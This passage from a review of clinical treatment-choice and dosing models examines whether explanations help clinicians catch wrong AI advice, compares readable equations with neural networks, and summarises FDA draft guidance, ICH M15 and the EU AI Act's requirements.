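Most of the antidepressant studies didn't separate variables that predict recovery on any drug from variables that predict which drug will work better. One team checked by testing its escitalopram and nortriptyline models on patients who took the other drug. The models scored 0.77 on their own drug and only 0.57 to 0.62 on the other, which suggests they had learned something specific to each drug. In another study, a model trained on patients taking sertraline did better than chance for patients on escitalopram, a similar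 drug. This could mean the two drugs help the same people, or that the model had learned who tends to recover on any treatment.

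## What do clinicians and regulators need in order to rely on such a model?

Clinicians need to recognize when a model's advice is wrong, and regulators need evidence that the model is accurate enough for a particular use. In most experiments, explanations have done little to help clinicians reject wrong advice. As of December 2026, none of the main rules in the United States or the European Union requires a model that a person can read, although some of the required evidence is easier to supply for an equation.

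### Trust and trustworthiness

A doctor trusts a model if she relies on its advice, and the model is trustworthy if she is right to do so. Raising doctors' trust in a model that isn't trustworthy makes care worse.

Suppose a doctor working alone chooses the better treatment for 70 of every 100 patients. She follows a model's advice for some patients and ignores it for the rest, but can't tell good advice from bad. The table shows how many patients then get the better treatment.

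| How often the model is right | She follows it for 60% of patients | She follows it for 90% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76 | 79 |
| 50% | 58 | 52 |

An explanation that only made the clinician more willing to follow advice would help three patients with the better model and harm six with the worse one. If it let her recognise all the bad advice and use her own judgement instead, 94 patients would get the better treatment with the better model and 85 with the worse one, so even a poor model would be worth having.

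Researchers have to show doctors some wrong advice to find out which of these an explanation does. Many studies ask doctors for their opinions instead. In one survey, 97 clinicians gave heat maps high ratings for trust and understanding. These maps colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. The review that reports this survey, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

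### Explanations and wrong advice

In the best-known experiment with wrong AI advice, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing breathing trouble in patients from short case descriptions. Some models gave deliberately biased advice, for example by overdiagnosing heart failure in people with a high body mass index. The models' explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays.

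| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without a model |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The harm from a biased model was far larger than the benefit from a good one. The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models, and that gain could have been due to chance.

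The imaging review describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The prediction added about 1.3 correct scans per surgeon, and the heat map added about 0.2 more, which wasn't statistically significant. The surgeons saw the three conditions in sequence, so even that small gain might have come from looking at the scans again.

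Explanations in words may work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists reading 20 cases were most accurate when the language model wrote out its reasoning step by step. One likely reason is that written reasoning about a diagnosis mentions things the radiologist can check on the scan. Doctors can check less of an argument about a treatment effect, because the record doesn't show what would have happened if the patient had been treated differently.

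In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs and colleagues gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant, with or without a model's recommendation. The recommendations didn't significantly improve the clinicians' choices. Wrong recommendations with a short, easy explanation made the choices significantly worse. Nobody knew which drug would have worked best, so the researchers had to define the right choice as the one a panel of experts preferred.

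*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested whether doctors pay attention to a model's explanations. The researchers shuffled the explanations of a neural network that recommends insulin doses, so that the stated reasons no longer matched the patient. Experts checked that the shuffled explanations weren't plausible by accident, and the doctors weren't warned about the change. If doctors are just as confident in a dose when the reasons for it are nonsense, they are treating the explanation as reassurance. The test covered only ten cases, so it would be worth repeating with more.

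### Do people catch more errors in a simple model?

All these experiments tested explanations of black boxes, so supporters of equations might reply that doctors would do better with a model they could read in full.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions, which were identical for both groups. People who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but people who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

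Most of these people had no expertise in property or statistics, and a pharmacologist reading a drug equation might do much better. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of explanations with heart specialists, warns that tests on lay people or oversimplified tasks often don't represent real work. Still, the result fits how people found the errors described in the fourth section. Finding that an equation's units are wrong, or that a tumour would reach infinite size on day 55, takes time for algebra that a doctor with ten minutes per patient doesn't have. Readability is therefore likely to help developers, pharmacologists and regulators more than doctors at the bedside.

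### Should medicine demand readable models?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, measured accuracy matters more than an explanation. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors rely on such drugs because they have seen them work.

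For treatment choice, this argument depends on being able to measure whether a model's advice helps. Hospital records can't show that without strong assumptions, but a randomised trial can. Researchers could randomly choose which patients receive the treatment the model recommends. The result would be valid for an equation or a neural network, whether or not anyone could understand how the model works.

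Such trials can be impractically large if the model's recommendations usually match doctors' choices. Suppose 20% of patients die, and following a model would change the treatment of one patient in five, cutting deaths among those patients from 20% to 15%. Across all patients, deaths would fall only from 20% to 19%, and a trial would need about 25,000 patients in each arm to detect this reliably. Researchers would need about 900 in each arm if they ran the model on everyone but randomised only the patients for whom its recommendation differed from the doctor's choice. A trial of that size is feasible for a common disease, though not for most rare ones.

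A trial measures the benefit of one version of a model in one kind of patient. It can show that a dosing model works for adults at the usual doses, but it provides little evidence about children or doses nobody in the trial received. Trials of aspirin have the same limitation, but aspirin's formula doesn't change, whereas developers can retrain a network every month.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that explaining a single prediction can assure a doctor that it is right. A heat map may highlight a region of the lung, but the doctor still has to guess what the model responded to there, and tends to assume it was what she would have looked for. Instead, they recommend testing the model thoroughly on patients from inside and outside the developer's hospital.

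Their doubts apply more strongly to treatment effects. A later test may reveal a wrong diagnosis, but a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment effect never sees how the patient would have done on a different treatment, so she doesn't learn from experience which explanations to distrust. However, the testing they recommend is also weaker here, because accurate forecasts in a second hospital don't show that a model picks the better treatment.

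Mangalam and Kiyono argue for readable models in *Stop comparing spells* (2026). They say researchers increasingly treat mathematical methods as oracles, to be accepted or rejected whole, when a method should be an argument that others can read and challenge. They accept that a readable model can be wrong about the mechanism. Their example is the QT interval, which is measured from a heart trace and which some drugs lengthen dangerously. The interval shortens as the heart beats faster, so machines correct for heart rate, and there are several formulas for this correction.

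Bazett's formula divides the QT interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root. For a patient with a heart rate of 100 beats per minute and a QT interval of 350 milliseconds, Bazett's formula gives 452 milliseconds and Fridericia's gives 415. A doctor using a cut-off of 450 might withhold a drug based on Bazett's result but prescribe it based on Fridericia's. Mangalam and Kiyono say that many doctors don't know which formula their machine uses. But anyone who reads the formulas can see that they make different assumptions about the heart, and can test which is closer to the truth.

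They don't want to ban black boxes. In their hypothetical example, a readable model catches 75% of cardiac arrests in intensive care and an opaque one catches 85%. They would accept the opaque model if researchers had seriously tried and failed to build an equally good readable one, the gain were large, and someone had thoroughly tested the model's behaviour.

Part of their case is stronger for treatment choice. Cardiac arrests are observable, so researchers can calculate the 75% and 85% figures, but records contain no comparable figure for how often a model picks the better treatment. When performance is uncertain, knowledge of the mechanism should count for more, especially if the model has to predict the effect of a dose that similar patients haven't received.

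But treatments chosen by mechanistic reasoning have also killed patients. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular beats were a sign of higher risk. This reasoning was easy to follow, but doctors learned it was wrong only when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths.

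One of Mangalam and Kiyono's examples also supports their argument less than they suggest. A widely used American algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted the cost of their care as a stand-in for their medical needs. A one-line equation for predicting cost would have had the same bias, though Mangalam and Kiyono blame opacity. To find the error, a reader needed to know what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, and would learn that more from documentation than from the model itself. Regulators' rules deal mainly with this kind of documentation.

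### What drug regulators ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft doesn't cover AI for discovering drugs, and software that advises doctors may instead count as a medical device, for which the FDA has separate guidance.

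The draft recommends that the company take seven steps: define the question, specify how it will use the model, rate the risk, plan how to show that the model is credible, carry out the plan, report the results and decide whether the model is good enough. The risk rating combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The decision would depend on the model alone, and a mistake could be fatal, so the model risk is high. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake would also be serious, but staff measure a sample from every batch as well, which reduces the model's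 influence and makes the model risk medium.

For high-risk models, the FDA may ask for a long list of details, including the model's structure and inputs, the reason for choosing that kind of model, the origin of the data, the training method, and results on independent test data with confidence intervals. The FDA says it doesn't endorse any particular technique. It wants evidence suited to the model's use, and its draft guidance doesn't require a readable model.

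If a person will work with the model, the FDA also wants companies to test the person and the model together. In the *JAMA* experiment, clinicians using a biased model did worse than clinicians with no model, which a test of the model alone could not have revealed.

The draft is less helpful on treatment effects. Its examples of performance measures, such as sensitivity and specificity, compare predictions with recorded outcomes. To evaluate predicted treatment effects, a company would need to add calibration for benefit or another measure from the previous section. The draft allows these measures but doesn't mention them.

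A second framework, M15, covers equations as well as AI. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted it in January 2026 as *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted it the same month, and the FDA's version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), followed in June. M15 is not legally binding, so companies can propose another approach.

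M15 uses much the same risk rating as the FDA's draft and adds a rating called model impact, which measures how far the company's approach departs from what regulators normally expect. The company records its ratings and the reasons for them in an assessment table. M15 also recommends writing a plan before the analysis and a report after it.

M15 comes close to favouring equations when it recommends that a model's structure and parameters be consistent, "when relevant", with what is known about the drug, the body and the disease. A company can show this consistency directly if each parameter is a clearance rate or a volume. But M15 lists machine learning among its accepted methods, so the recommendation can't mean that every parameter needs a medical meaning.

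### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding law and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that EU device law requires an outside body to assess. Software that recommends doses could fall into this group. The Act's Annex III lists other high-risk uses, such as deciding who can receive public benefits or which emergency patients to see first.

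| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| Article 14, human oversight | People can oversee the system effectively | The same dates |
| Article 86, explanation | People affected by a decision can get an explanation of the AI's role | 2 August 2026, for most Annex III uses only |

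The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements to these later dates because technical standards weren't ready. A system already on sale when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Device makers had lobbied to follow only device law, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that they didn't get this. They may still get part of it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move AI requirements for devices into device law.

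The transparency requirement in Article 13, as the European Commission publishes it, concerns a system's output, not whether the model itself is readable. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits and, "where applicable", how the system can help explain its output. A neural network with good instructions could therefore meet this requirement when an equation with poor instructions would not.

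Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it behaves unexpectedly (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this duty, which falls on the companies that provide the systems. Awareness is a modest aim, because a doctor can know about automation bias and still be unable to tell that a particular dose is wrong.

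Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them. It doesn't cover medical devices unless their use is also listed in Annex III, so a patient whose doctor follows a dosing program would usually have no right under it. Even for Annex III uses, it may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then.

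The Act may also treat identical equations differently depending on where they came from. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate its output. A program that applies an equation a pharmacologist wrote by hand may not meet that definition, but a program that applies the same equation might if ODE discovery produced it.

### One framework, two dosing models

M15 applies to both equations and networks, so it allows a direct comparison. Suppose a company is developing a new form of tacrolimus, the transplant drug discussed earlier. It wants the label to include instructions for changing the dose after a patient's first blood tests. One team proposes a pharmacological equation, and another a network like the dose-shift model of Maurel and colleagues.

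Most of the assessment table would be the same for both. If no trial has tested the dosing rule, the model's influence is high. Too little tacrolimus can lead to rejection of the new organ and too much can damage the kidneys, so the consequence of a wrong decision is high too. Model risk is therefore high whichever model the company uses. Model impact would probably be higher for the network, because regulators have long experience with pharmacological equations. The supporting documents would differ more:

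| What M15 recommends | Equation | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Checked calculations | Code, plus examples a reviewer can redo by hand | Code, stored parameters and software versions |
| Relevant data | Patients used to fit the constants | Training patients, plus the simulator if some were simulated |
| Consistency with pharmacology | Each term's meaning, and constants compared with published values | Proof of built-in rules, and tests such as whether a higher dose raises exposure |
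| Assumptions and alternatives | Comparison of rival clearance terms | Comparison of rival network designs |
| Uncertainty | Ranges for the constants and the predicted exposure | Ranges for the predicted exposure, and results from repeated training |
| Independent test | Error in new patients after a change of dose | The same |

The equation's clearest advantage is that it makes consistency with pharmacology easier to show. A reviewer who knows that the body clears a smaller fraction of the drug at high levels can look for that in the clearance term. With the network, the company would have to run the model at many doses and show that predicted exposure rises faster than the dose.

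The independent test matters most for both models. It has to include dose changes, because in the simulations by Maurel and colleagues, testing only at current doses would have hidden the wrong clearance term. Dosing is easier to test than most treatment decisions, because doctors can measure the same patient's exposure before and after a dose change. However, the patient may have changed in the meantime, and doctors choose whose dose to change, so a trial that assigned dose changes at random would be better.

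The network's test on 32 real patients would be too small for a high-risk use, in which a mistake could cause a patient to lose a kidney. The company could collect more data or run a trial of the dosing rule itself. With a trial, the label would depend less on the model, which would lower the model's influence and therefore its risk rating, whether the rule came from the equation or the network.
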